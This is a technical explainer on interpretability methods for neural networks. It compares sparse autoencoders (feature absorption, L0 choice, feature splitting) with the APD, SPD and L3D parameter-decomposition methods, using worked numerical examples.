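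One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity to the S probe (the dot product of the two directions, each scaled to length 1) was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than ablating any other latent. After the probe's direction was removed from it, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent therefore carried the information about this word's first letter.

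Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own L1 and TopK autoencoders for other small models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates.

Absorption is easy to miss because people usually name a latent after the inputs that activate it most, and those inputs look right. Finding the cases where the latent fails to fire takes labelled examples on which it should. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the width or L0 did not remove the problem. They suggest sparsity penalties that allow for hierarchies among features, but they did not test any.

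### An L0 that is too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, close to the number of features that are really active, and that other values produce wrong latents. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice and compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against it.

Their simplest example has two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, both of size 1. f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The autoencoder has two latents but can activate only one at a time. Latent 2 points along f₂, and latent 1 points along αf₁ + (1 − α)f₂, scaled to length 1. At α = 1, latent 1 represents only f₁. At α = 0.6, it points along 0.83f₁ + 0.55f₂.

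| Squared error | Clean latent, α = 1 | Mixed latent, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone (40% of inputs) | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features (40%) | 1 | 0.077 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.4 | 0.154 |

When both features occur, the clean latent loses f₂, while the mixed latent reconstructs the pair as (1.15, 0.77), close to the correct (1, 1). This improvement outweighs the mixed latent's errors when f₁ occurs alone. But the example fixes latent 2 along f₂, where it is useless because f₂ never occurs alone. If latent 2 could move to f₁ + f₂, latent 1 could stay clean and the error would be zero. This solution is an example of absorption because f₂ is a special case of f₁ here.

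Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for perpendicular features. If some inputs have more active features than the number of latents the autoencoder may use per input, tilting a latent slightly towards an omitted feature lowers the average error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the loss, and gradient descent will move away from it.

The same mixing occurred in a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With only five active latents, a dictionary of the correct features had an error of 4.88, while the trained autoencoder reached 2.73 with mixed features. On a plot of error against L0, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse. Features that tend not to occur together were also mixed, with a negative sign. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could then include a negative component of a "Harry Potter"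 feature.

An L0 that was too low damaged every latent, while one that was too high left many intact. Raising L0 from 2 to the correct 11 during training did not fully repair the latents, but lowering it from 20 to 11 produced correct ones. Starting high is therefore safer when the right value is unknown.

A very high L0 can still do a lot of harm. In Bal's toy network, described earlier, an average input contains fewer than two features. A TopK autoencoder with four active latents had a latent close to each of the 22 features that the network represented well. With 13 active latents, only about 11% of the features had a latent close to them, even though the reconstruction error was over 30 times lower.

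To choose L0 for a real network, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the latents' decoder directions overlap:

overlap = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap more. In the test with 50 features, this overlap was lowest at the correct L0. In BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0, the overlap jumped for both models when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 *sparse probing* tasks, which test how well a few latents can detect a known concept, also peaked near 200. Most of the public autoencoders surveyed have an L0 below 100.

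The overlap is better at revealing an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. The method also requires training a series of autoencoders. Adjusting L0 automatically during training worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

A single L0 may not suit every latent either. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25–50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50–100 in the later ones, and the best value differed between letters. The figure of 200 is therefore a reason to distrust very sparse autoencoders, but not a reason to use 200 in every case.

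Even the correct L0 does not guarantee correct latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. The features differed greatly in frequency, as they seem to in language models. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, the last of which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. The autoencoders mostly found the frequent features, because the rarest occurred about once in 300,000 inputs and contributed almost nothing to the average error.

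More powerful encoders can make this worse. *SynthSAEBench* tested *matching pursuit* autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to fit the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. These autoencoders lowered the reconstruction error by exploiting overlaps between feature directions, without learning the features.

### Splitting, and the search for basic units

The number of latents in the dictionary also affects what they represent. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in one autoencoder. A larger autoencoder had three base64 latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This is called *feature splitting*. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". They detect a split by checking whether a classifier improves markedly when it can use one more latent, and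 they found more splits in sparser autoencoders.

Splitting need not be a problem in itself, since the pieces are easy to find and a researcher can use them together. But it makes it harder to claim that an autoencoder has found the network's own basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. Most of their tests used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

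One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. Latents whose cosine similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder were new, including one for the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some features entirely, as well as merging others.

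Larger dictionaries can cause a different problem, in which a single latent represents a combination of independent features. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. An autoencoder with six latents needs two of them to represent a blue square. One with nine latents can have a separate latent for each combination, so it needs only one. A sparsity penalty therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". The description-length formula from earlier favours it too, at about B + 3.2 bits per input compared with 2B + 5.2. Its only disadvantage under that formula is the extra bits needed to describe three more decoder columns, which are spread over all the inputs.

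Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of one with 49,152 latents. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes the "Einstein" latent.

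They conclude that no single size gives a complete set of indivisible units, so they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. They studied only two fairly small language models, and their method does not predict which size a task needs.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

So far, a feature has usually counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction is close to it. But the encoder decides when that latent fires, and it may not fire when the feature is present. In July 2026, Bal, an independent researcher, tested this on the toy network mentioned above, using one TopK autoencoder with four active latents and one with 13. Both had 128 latents in total. For each of the 22 well-represented features, Bal found the latent with the closest decoder direction and tested its effects in two ways:

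- On inputs containing only that feature, Bal ablated the latent and compared the drop in the network's output for that feature with the change in its other outputs.
- On inputs without the feature, Bal forced the latent on and checked whether the output for that feature rose.

In the first run, 17 of the 22 closest latents in the autoencoder with 13 active latents never fired on their feature, so ablating them had no effect. In the autoencoder with four active latents, only two never fired. The 22 include matches below the usual threshold for recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, so 77% (17 of 22) is not the failure rate among recovered features. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes the 17 as having met that threshold. When Bal retrained both autoencoders under stricter controls on random variation, the autoencoder with 13 active latents had 18 matches that met the threshold,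 of which 3 never fired. The one with four had 22, of which 2 never fired.

All five failures in the second run had the same cause. The toy network stores some features as pairs that point in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one latent for each pair. That latent fires for one feature, but the ReLU keeps it off for the other. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, so it matches the same latent to both features. Matching by signed similarity would not have counted the five missing features as recovered. A latent that can't detect a feature can still steer the network towards it. When Bal set these latents to negative values, the output for the missing feature rose sharply, while the other outputs changed little.

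There is much less evidence from a real language model. Bal tested a public GPT-2 autoencoder on 83 concepts, with eight positive and eight negative prompts for each, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a close enough latent, and one of those seven latents never fired. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These results could be due to the autoencoder or to Bal's rough estimates of the concepts' directions. A simple precaution is to check that a latent fires on examples of its supposed feature before relying on it. Using the latent for steering requires a separate test.

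### Whether sparser latents are easier to understand or more useful

Automated scores give some evidence that sparser latents are easier to interpret. In a typical test, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Using such a score, *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that TopK and BatchTopK latents tended to be less interpretable at k = 128 than at k = 32. Training a single autoencoder to reconstruct well at every k up to 128 almost eliminated the drop. Having more active latents therefore does not seem to make them harder to understand if training also puts the most important ones first.

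*CE-Bench* (2025) uses a different score, which rose on Gemma-2-2B as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries. The two results are compatible because a latent for "starts with S" can look very clear while failing to activate on the word "short".

Whether sparser latents are more useful depends on the task. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents at low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, while those at high L0 caught more cases but had more false positives. *SynthSAEBench* found the same trade-off on artificial data with known features.

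Korznikov and colleagues give a reason to be careful with all such scores. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B but kept the decoder directions close to their random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), detecting concepts with a single latent (0.69 compared with 0.72), and editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72). In the last test, the goal is, for example, to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

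The restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. The encoder was also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58. Training the directions therefore helps, but a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence that the directions are the network's own features.

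### Imperfect latents and the limits of activations

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. Leask and colleagues argue that autoencoders can be useful even if they do not find canonical units. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a position paper whose title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns*, states the defenders' case.

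This defence is strongest when researchers use a latent only as a lead. A "starts with S" latent with exceptions still suggests that the network represents first letters. A researcher can then collect labelled examples and train a probe, since probes detected first letters better than any latent did. Using the latent for monitoring is much riskier, because an inactive latent does not show that the feature is absent. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about using latents to monitor bias or deception. Autoencoders also tend to miss rare features, which limits their use for discovery.

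Better sparsity constraints might prevent some of these failures. Absorption and "blue square" latents arise because they reduce the number of active latents, and mixing at low L0 because the limit is too tight. The loss of rare features has more to do with the reconstruction error, which gives them little weight. Bal's opposite pairs come from the way the network packs its features, combined with an encoder that passes only positive values, and can arise without any sparsity pressure.

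A penalty on activations cannot fully determine which units are the right ones. Six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, can rebuild the same activations as nine latents, one for each combination. If the network's later weights use colour and shape separately, the six latents describe the computation better, but activations at a single layer do not contain that information. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which do contain it, but researchers still have to test whether its components also split when more of them are available.

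## Limiting how many weight components each input needs

A network rarely uses all of its weights on one input. A weight contributes nothing if it multiplies a zero activation or feeds a neuron that the ReLU keeps off. Parameter decomposition uses this by rewriting the trained weights as a sum of components and limiting how many each input needs.

In this example, a layer has two inputs, two neurons and no biases. Neuron 1 has weights (2, 0) and neuron 2 has weights (1, −2). The table lists three components that add up to these weights.

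| Component | Weights into neuron 1 | Weights into neuron 2 | Effect on input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | Adds 2 to neuron 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | Subtracts 1 from neuron 2 |
| C | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | None |

On the input (1, 1), the neurons receive 2 and −1, so the layer outputs 2 and 0 after the ReLU. C contributes nothing because it reads the difference between the two inputs, which is zero. B pushes neuron 2 below zero, but the neuron would output 0 even without B. The layer therefore needs only A on this input. On (1, 0) it needs A and C, and on (0, 1) it needs none of them.

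The same weights could also be split into one component for each of the two input coordinates. That split needs two components on (1, 1) but only one on (1, 0), so the better split depends on how often each input occurs. Training has to find the components while also learning which inputs need them.

### Keeping the k most important components

Braun and colleagues published the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. They treat all the weights of the target network (the trained network under study) as one long vector θ. Each component P is a vector of the same length, so a single component can include weights from several layers. One loss makes the components add up to the trained weights:

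faithfulness loss = mean of (θ − Σ P_c)²

The mean is over all the weights. Without this loss, training could find components that produce the right outputs through a different calculation, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

To find out exactly which components an input needs, researchers would have to run the network with every possible combination of components removed. APD uses a cheaper estimate, called an *attribution*:

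attribution of P_c = √(mean over outputs of (slope · P_c)²)

For each output, the slope is the vector of rates at which that output changes with each weight. Its dot product with P_c estimates how much the output would change without component c. In the example, on the input (1, 1), output 1 has a slope of 1 for both of neuron 1's weights. Output 2 has a slope of zero for every weight because its neuron is off. The dot products for A are 2 and 0, which gives an attribution of √((2² + 0²)/2), or about 1.41. B and C get zero, so the estimate matches the exact answer here.

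APD then adds up only the k components with the largest attributions, runs the network again with this sum as its weights, and compares the result with the original output:

minimality loss = difference between f(x; θ) and f(x; sum of the top k)

For toy networks, the difference is the squared error. Language models output probabilities, so the difference is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training on this loss makes the selected components better at reproducing the output, which tends to increase their attributions on similar inputs. A third loss penalises the rank of each component to keep the component simple.

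Braun and colleagues choose the components over a whole batch, as BatchTopK autoencoders do with latents, so k is the average number used per input. In some experiments they also trained the second run to match the target network's hidden activations, since the selected components might otherwise compute the right output in a different way. They are unsure how close this match should be. In theory, unused components still add some noise to the hidden activations, which a later nonlinear step removes.

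They also tried replacing the fixed k with an Lp penalty on the attributions, much like the penalty in the older autoencoders. This worked less well in early tests, and they do not know why.

### What goes wrong with attributions and a fixed k

Attributions can miss components that matter. Suppose a neuron receives +3 from one component and −4 from another. The total is negative, so the neuron is off, its slope is zero, and both components get an attribution of zero. Yet without the second component, the neuron's output would rise from 0 to 3. Braun and colleagues warn of a similar failure in attention layers, where the function that turns scores into proportions can become almost flat. If these errors lead APD to select the wrong components, it also trains the wrong ones.

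The results also depend heavily on k. One of Braun and colleagues' toy networks has 100 input features, each present on 1% of inputs, so inputs contain one feature on average. They expected one component per feature, which suggests k = 1. But the number of features varies from batch to batch, and with k = 1 about half of all batches contain more features than the number of components APD can use. Some components then learned to handle two features.

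Braun and colleagues used k = 1.28 instead, which allows 2,621 active components in a batch of 2,048 inputs. Almost every batch needs fewer than that, by over 500 on average, and APD used the extra components to spread the work for some features over several components. When they limited this decomposition to one component per input, its error was large for a noticeable share of the features. Researchers can calculate a sensible k from the data for a toy network, but nobody knows how many components an input to a language model should need.

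APD also needs a lot of memory and compute. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and Braun and colleagues trained 130 components to find 100 because some become inactive during training. They estimate that memory grows with the square of the number of weights in the worst case. Calculating the attributions takes one backward pass for each output, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs.

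APD needed a lot of tuning even on small networks. Braun and colleagues tested it on a network they built by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, and small changes in APD's settings led to very different results. The decomposition they present is only approximately correct, and they say they cherry-picked it from many runs.

Limiting each component to rank one in each layer almost stopped APD from spreading features over several components, even with k = 1.28. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one, so it has less room to hold several functions or fragments of them.

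### Predicting how far a piece can be ablated

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, build the whole method from rank-one pieces. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into *subcomponents*:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from a direction V_c and writes to a direction U_c. Its *inner activation* is the dot product of V_c with the incoming activations. The subcomponent multiplies U_c by its inner activation and adds the result to the layer's output. A, B and C in the example are subcomponents, and C reads from (1, −1) and writes to neuron 2.

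A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which is necessary if the network computes with features in superposition. Subcomponents also take little memory. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while storing one of its subcomponents takes only 3,840 numbers, so about 600 subcomponents take as much memory as the full matrix.

SPD gives each subcomponent a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 on every input, rather than using attributions and k. If g is 0, multiplying the subcomponent by any number from 0 to 1 should leave the network's output unchanged. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. Measuring g directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict it from the inner activation. Most of these networks have 16 hidden neurons, and a final step keeps their output between 0 and 1.

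SPD checks the predictions by ablating subcomponents at random. At each training step, it draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by a *mask*:

m = g + (1 − g) r

The mask can fall anywhere between g and 1. With W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ as the masked weights, two losses determine the importances:

stochastic reconstruction loss = difference between f(x; W) and f(x; W′)

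importance penalty = Σ gᵖ

With only the first of these losses, SPD could set every importance to 1, which would leave all the masks at 1 and reproduce the output perfectly. The penalty pushes each importance down until the random masks begin to damage the output.

The full training loss also includes APD's faithfulness loss and a second reconstruction loss, which masks one weight matrix at a time and leaves the others unmasked. Bushnaq and colleagues include this second loss because masking all the matrices at once gives noisy gradients. They found that one random draw of the masks per training step was enough.

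Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give two reasons for using random masks. First, a subcomponent whose importance has fallen to 0 still takes part in the calculation, so training can still reveal that the network needs it. Second, the importance becomes a lower limit on how active the subcomponent must be, because every mask above it also has to work.

Random masks also expose subcomponents that cancel each other. Suppose one adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents together. Random masks rarely scale the two equally, so the output usually changes and SPD has to treat both as important. Random draws can still miss harmful combinations of masks, and a later version of the method searches for these deliberately.

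### One training step by hand

The layer from the beginning of this section can show what a single step does. The input is again (1, 1), and the correct output is (2, 0). Suppose that training has reached the following importances and that SPD draws these values of r:

| Subcomponent | Importance g | Random number r | Mask m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

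With these masks, neuron 1 receives 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Neuron 2 receives 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 from B and nothing from C, and the ReLU turns this into 0. The output is (1.6, 0), so the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. The faithfulness loss is zero because the three subcomponents still add up to the original weights. With p = 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the importance penalty is 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.12, which brings the total loss to 0.28.

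The squared error, 4(1 − m)², has a slope of −8 × 0.2 = −1.6 with respect to the mask m. Since r is 0.5, the mask changes half as much as A's importance g, so the error's slope with respect to g is −0.8. The penalty adds 0.1, making the total slope −0.7, so gradient descent raises A's importance.

B and C do not affect the output on this input, so they feel only the penalty's slope of +0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the three importances would move from 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.67, 0.39 and 0.19. (In practice, gradient descent changes the small networks that predict the importances, so the importances move less directly.)

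If the layer received this input repeatedly, B and C would fall to zero, and A would rise until the reconstruction error and the penalty balanced. Averaged over all values of r, the loss from A is 4(1 − g)²/3 + 0.1g, which is lowest when g is about 0.96.

The step also affects the weights. The masked output of 1.6 is too low, so the reconstruction loss pushes A's weight up from 2. The subcomponents then no longer add up to the original matrix, so the faithfulness loss pulls the weight back. The upward push weakens as A's importance approaches 1.

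Suppose instead that the predicted importance of A had wrongly fallen to 0. Its mask would then equal r, and with r = 0.5 the output would be 1 instead of 2. The error would rise to 1, and its gradient would push the importance back up. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the limiting function from blocking this gradient by replacing its flat part below 0 with a slope of 0.01. APD can't correct the mistake this way on that input, because components outside the top k get no gradient from the minimality loss.

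### Why splitting costs more and the weights keep their size

An Lp penalty on an autoencoder's latents needs p to be at most 1 to encourage sparsity. With p = 2, one latent of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, two identical latents of strength 0.5 add a total of 0.5, and ten of strength 0.1 add a total of 0.1. Replacing one active latent with many weak ones therefore lowers the penalty.

SPD's penalty does not have this problem, because importance measures whether the network can do without a subcomponent, not how large the subcomponent is. Suppose A splits into two identical halves, each adding 1 to neuron 1. The layer still needs both halves to output 2, so both have an importance near 1 and the penalty roughly doubles. With p = 2 and the same coefficient of 0.1, the lowest average loss on this input is about 0.093 if A stays whole and 0.171 if it splits.

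Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 1 for their smallest networks and p = 2 for the others, and expect that many values would work for the simpler networks. One disadvantage of a large p is that small unnecessary importances disappear slowly. At p = 2, the penalty pushes down an importance of 0.01 only a hundredth as strongly as an importance of 1.

The same distinction between importance and size explains why SPD avoids shrinkage. In the hand-worked example, the penalty underestimates A's importance as 0.96 although the layer needs all of A, just as an L1 penalty underestimates latent values. But an importance of 0.96 only allows the mask to fall as low as 0.96. A keeps its full weight of 2, and setting every mask to 1 restores the original network.

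In APD, the rank penalty acts on the sizes of the components. If one component shrinks, the components no longer sum to the target weights, and others have to make up the difference. The penalty therefore works against the faithfulness loss. SPD removes this conflict and has one fewer coefficient to tune.

SPD's penalty coefficient still needs tuning, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that its exact value matters much less than that of k. In an idealised case with no noise and no influence from inactive subcomponents, any coefficient above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one. Real networks have interference between features, so a very small coefficient is not enough.

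### Tests on networks with known components

The pentagon network described earlier is a natural first test because its weights have an obvious decomposition. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and an absent feature multiplies its column by zero, so a good method should find one component for each column. Braun and colleagues tested this with five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten, and Bushnaq and colleagues repeated both tests with SPD.

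Both methods found the right directions. The average cosine similarity between the columns and their best-matching components was at least 0.996 for APD and 1.000 for SPD. The lengths differed more. The table gives the length of each matching component column divided by that of the original column, averaged over the features.

| Network | Size ratio under APD | Size ratio under SPD |
|---|---|---|
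| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.935 | 1.010 |

APD's components were 7–11% too short, while SPD's were within about 1% of the right length. SPD also needed less tuning and gave the same result with different random seeds. In the smaller network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents and left 15 of them with almost no weight.

**An inserted identity matrix.** Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether SPD would use spare subcomponents for splitting, as an autoencoder can use extra latents. They inserted an identity matrix, which passes on its input unchanged, into the middle of each network, between the step that compresses the features and the step that reads them out. A transcoder for this step could learn a separate latent for every feature and so look sparser than one that passed on the whole activation. SPD instead used two subcomponents for the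 two-dimensional identity matrix and ten for the ten-dimensional one, the fewest that can add up to each matrix. APD failed to find a correct decomposition.

More pieces do not help in the pentagon example, where five incur a higher penalty than two. Suppose each of the five features had its own rank-one piece, which read the feature's direction and wrote it back at full strength. On an input with one feature, that feature's piece would be enough. But the five pieces would add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, which the faithfulness loss penalizes. Scaling each piece to 0.4 of its strength fixes the sum, but then each restores only 40% of its feature, so the other pieces are needed too. A sixth component could instead subtract the excess, but the random masks would keep switching it partly on and spoil the output.

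The identity test provides good evidence that SPD does not split a plain linear step just because it has extra subcomponents. A layer in a language model may do something more complicated, and the test provides little evidence about that case.

In a harder test, a network with only 50 neurons has to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 input features. A residual connection carries the x term past the neurons. One weight matrix leads into the neurons and another leads out of them.

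SPD split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each feature. Each subcomponent used the same neurons as the original network did for that feature, with almost the same strengths. SPD split the output matrix into only 50 subcomponents, and many of these were important even when the input contained a single feature. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as one component of rank 50, which carries the neurons' results back to the rest of the network whatever the input. The individual subcomponents have no meaning of their own, because other sets of 50 rank-one matrices would add up to the same component.

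APD had instead found 100 components for the output matrix, each roughly matching one feature. Bushnaq and colleagues believe a poorly chosen k caused this. They point out that SPD reproduces the network's computations more accurately, and that some of APD's components partly handled a second feature.

However, SPD's result also depends on the penalty coefficient. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the coefficient too large, SPD split the output matrix as well into about one subcomponent per feature. The importances fell far below 1 and the reconstruction losses were high, which is a reason to reject that result. With too small a coefficient, several input subcomponents became important for the same feature. In this test, SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it could not have found more than 100 for the input matrix.

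There is also some doubt that this network computes 100 functions with its 50 neurons. It seemed to because it performs better than a network that handles 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes this advantage to an unintended effect of the design. The network's fixed random input and output directions overlap slightly, so the features leak into one another, and the neurons can reduce the error by partly correcting the leak. The advantage grows with the amount of leakage and disappears when there is none.

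This makes the network a poor test of whether SPD can untangle computations in superposition. The comparison between SPD's subcomponents and the network's actual weights is still valid, because it does not depend on why the network learned those weights. The input matrix is also an easy case, because it reads the 100 features from a space of 1,000 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular.

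Deeper versions of the network spread the same kind of task over two or three layers. APD worked on two layers, though with more mistakes than before, and had difficulty with three. SPD found one component per feature in both cases, even though it had several hundred subcomponents available per matrix. Each of these components used neurons from every layer. SPD also found a single large output component again, this time spanning all the layers.

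SPD's decompositions of these deeper networks depended on the random seed, even though the networks are small, possibly because some starting weights are unlucky. Anyone who uses SPD should therefore run it with several seeds. In the two-layer case, the subcomponents also tended to use their neurons slightly more strongly than the original network did. Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain this but suspect that better settings would fix it.

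### Sparse gradients instead of sparse weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces another approach, L3D, which looks for directions in weight space that affect the network's output on some inputs but not others. For each input, L3D picks a second input at random and measures how far apart the network's two outputs are. It then calculates the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights, which shows how small changes in the weights would move the first output towards or away from the second.

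L3D learns a set of low-rank directions so that a few of them can rebuild each of these gradients. It keeps the largest 10% of the coefficients in a batch and trains the directions to minimise the reconstruction error. The method resembles a BatchTopK autoencoder for gradients. Unlike APD and SPD, L3D does not require its directions to add up to the network's weights.

On the pentagon network, L3D found one direction per feature, each nearly parallel to the correct one. The reconstruction error was still 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that occur together. In a network that mixes ten features through five hidden neurons, the error was 6.4%. Moving the weights along a learned direction mostly changed the outputs that depended on the matching feature. This also held in a deeper network that squares its inputs, although very large weight changes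 also affected other outputs.

A fixed k also caused problems for L3D on the squaring network. Only five directions were available, so keeping 10% of the coefficients allowed an average of half a direction per input. The error was 32%, and adding more directions reduced it.

Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories. Many of the 100 directions had a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and they did little tuning.

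L3D's main limitation is that a gradient describes only the effects of small changes. A direction that doesn't affect the output for an input when the weights move slightly could still matter if researchers removed it entirely. L3D assumes that small changes predict the effects of large ones. The L3D paper suggests this may be true of current networks because they have more weights than they need. SPD tests large changes directly by ablating whole subcomponents.

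### From toy networks to text

SPD's original importance predictors take only one number as input, the subcomponent's inner activation at the current position. Christensen and Smith point out that this can fail on text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the two occurrences of "bank" may produce the same inner activation, so the predictor would give them the same importance even though the second matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore add a small attention layer so that the predictor can use information from other positions, but this slows training.

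One test of SPD used a two-layer, attention-only network. One token appears twice in each sequence, and the network has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. This takes two steps. The first layer records which token came before each position, and the second uses that record to find the right token and copy it. SPD found both steps. It used a single subcomponent in five of the six weight matrices. The sixth matrix, which copies the answer, needed 11, probably because a single direction cannot clearly distinguish 128 possible tokens.

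The decomposed network's outputs closely matched the original's, but its attention pattern in the first layer was noticeably different. This may be harmless, since the answer depends on only two positions in that layer, the first appearance of the repeated token and the token right after it.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the directions of one or two of these in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport for one athlete, while hardly affecting its prediction for the other.

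With so little data, most subcomponents are unused on both sentences, so SPD can train some of them into a new, smaller circuit that gives the right answers but reveals nothing about GPT-2. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith mask a random selection of layers at each step and leave the rest unchanged, so that each masked layer has to work with layers from the original model.

Bushnaq and colleagues kept the importance penalty and the random masks in their 2026 work on the four-layer language model mentioned earlier. They started with 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 were still in use at the end of training, and an average token needed 205 of them. This low count is less impressive if each subcomponent does several unrelated jobs, and they saw signs that some did two, one when the inner activation was positive and another when it was negative.

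## Making each weight component simple

A decomposition can use few components on each input if each component does a lot, so parameter decomposition needs a second penalty to keep each component small.

### The description-length formula

Braun and colleagues derive both pressures from one formula. As in the formula for SAEs, a sender lists the units in use on each input, which here are components with their attributions. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits, and each rank-one matrix inside it adds α bits for its attribution:

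description length = sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank)

A component's rank here is the number of rank-one matrices needed to build it, summed over the weight matrices it contributes to. The first term penalizes the number of active components, and the second penalizes their size.

Take C = 1,024 and α = 8, and consider two rank-one matrices. For an input that uses both, describing them as separate components takes 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits, while describing them as one component of rank two takes 10 + 16 = 26 bits, because the merged component needs only one name. For an input that uses only one of them, the description takes 18 bits if they are separate and 26 if they are merged. Merging therefore saves 10 bits on each input that uses both and adds 8 bits on each input that uses only one, so it reduces the total only if the two are used together often enough.

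α starts out as a number of bits but in practice sets the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0 it always pays to merge, and the result is the original network as a single component. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one.

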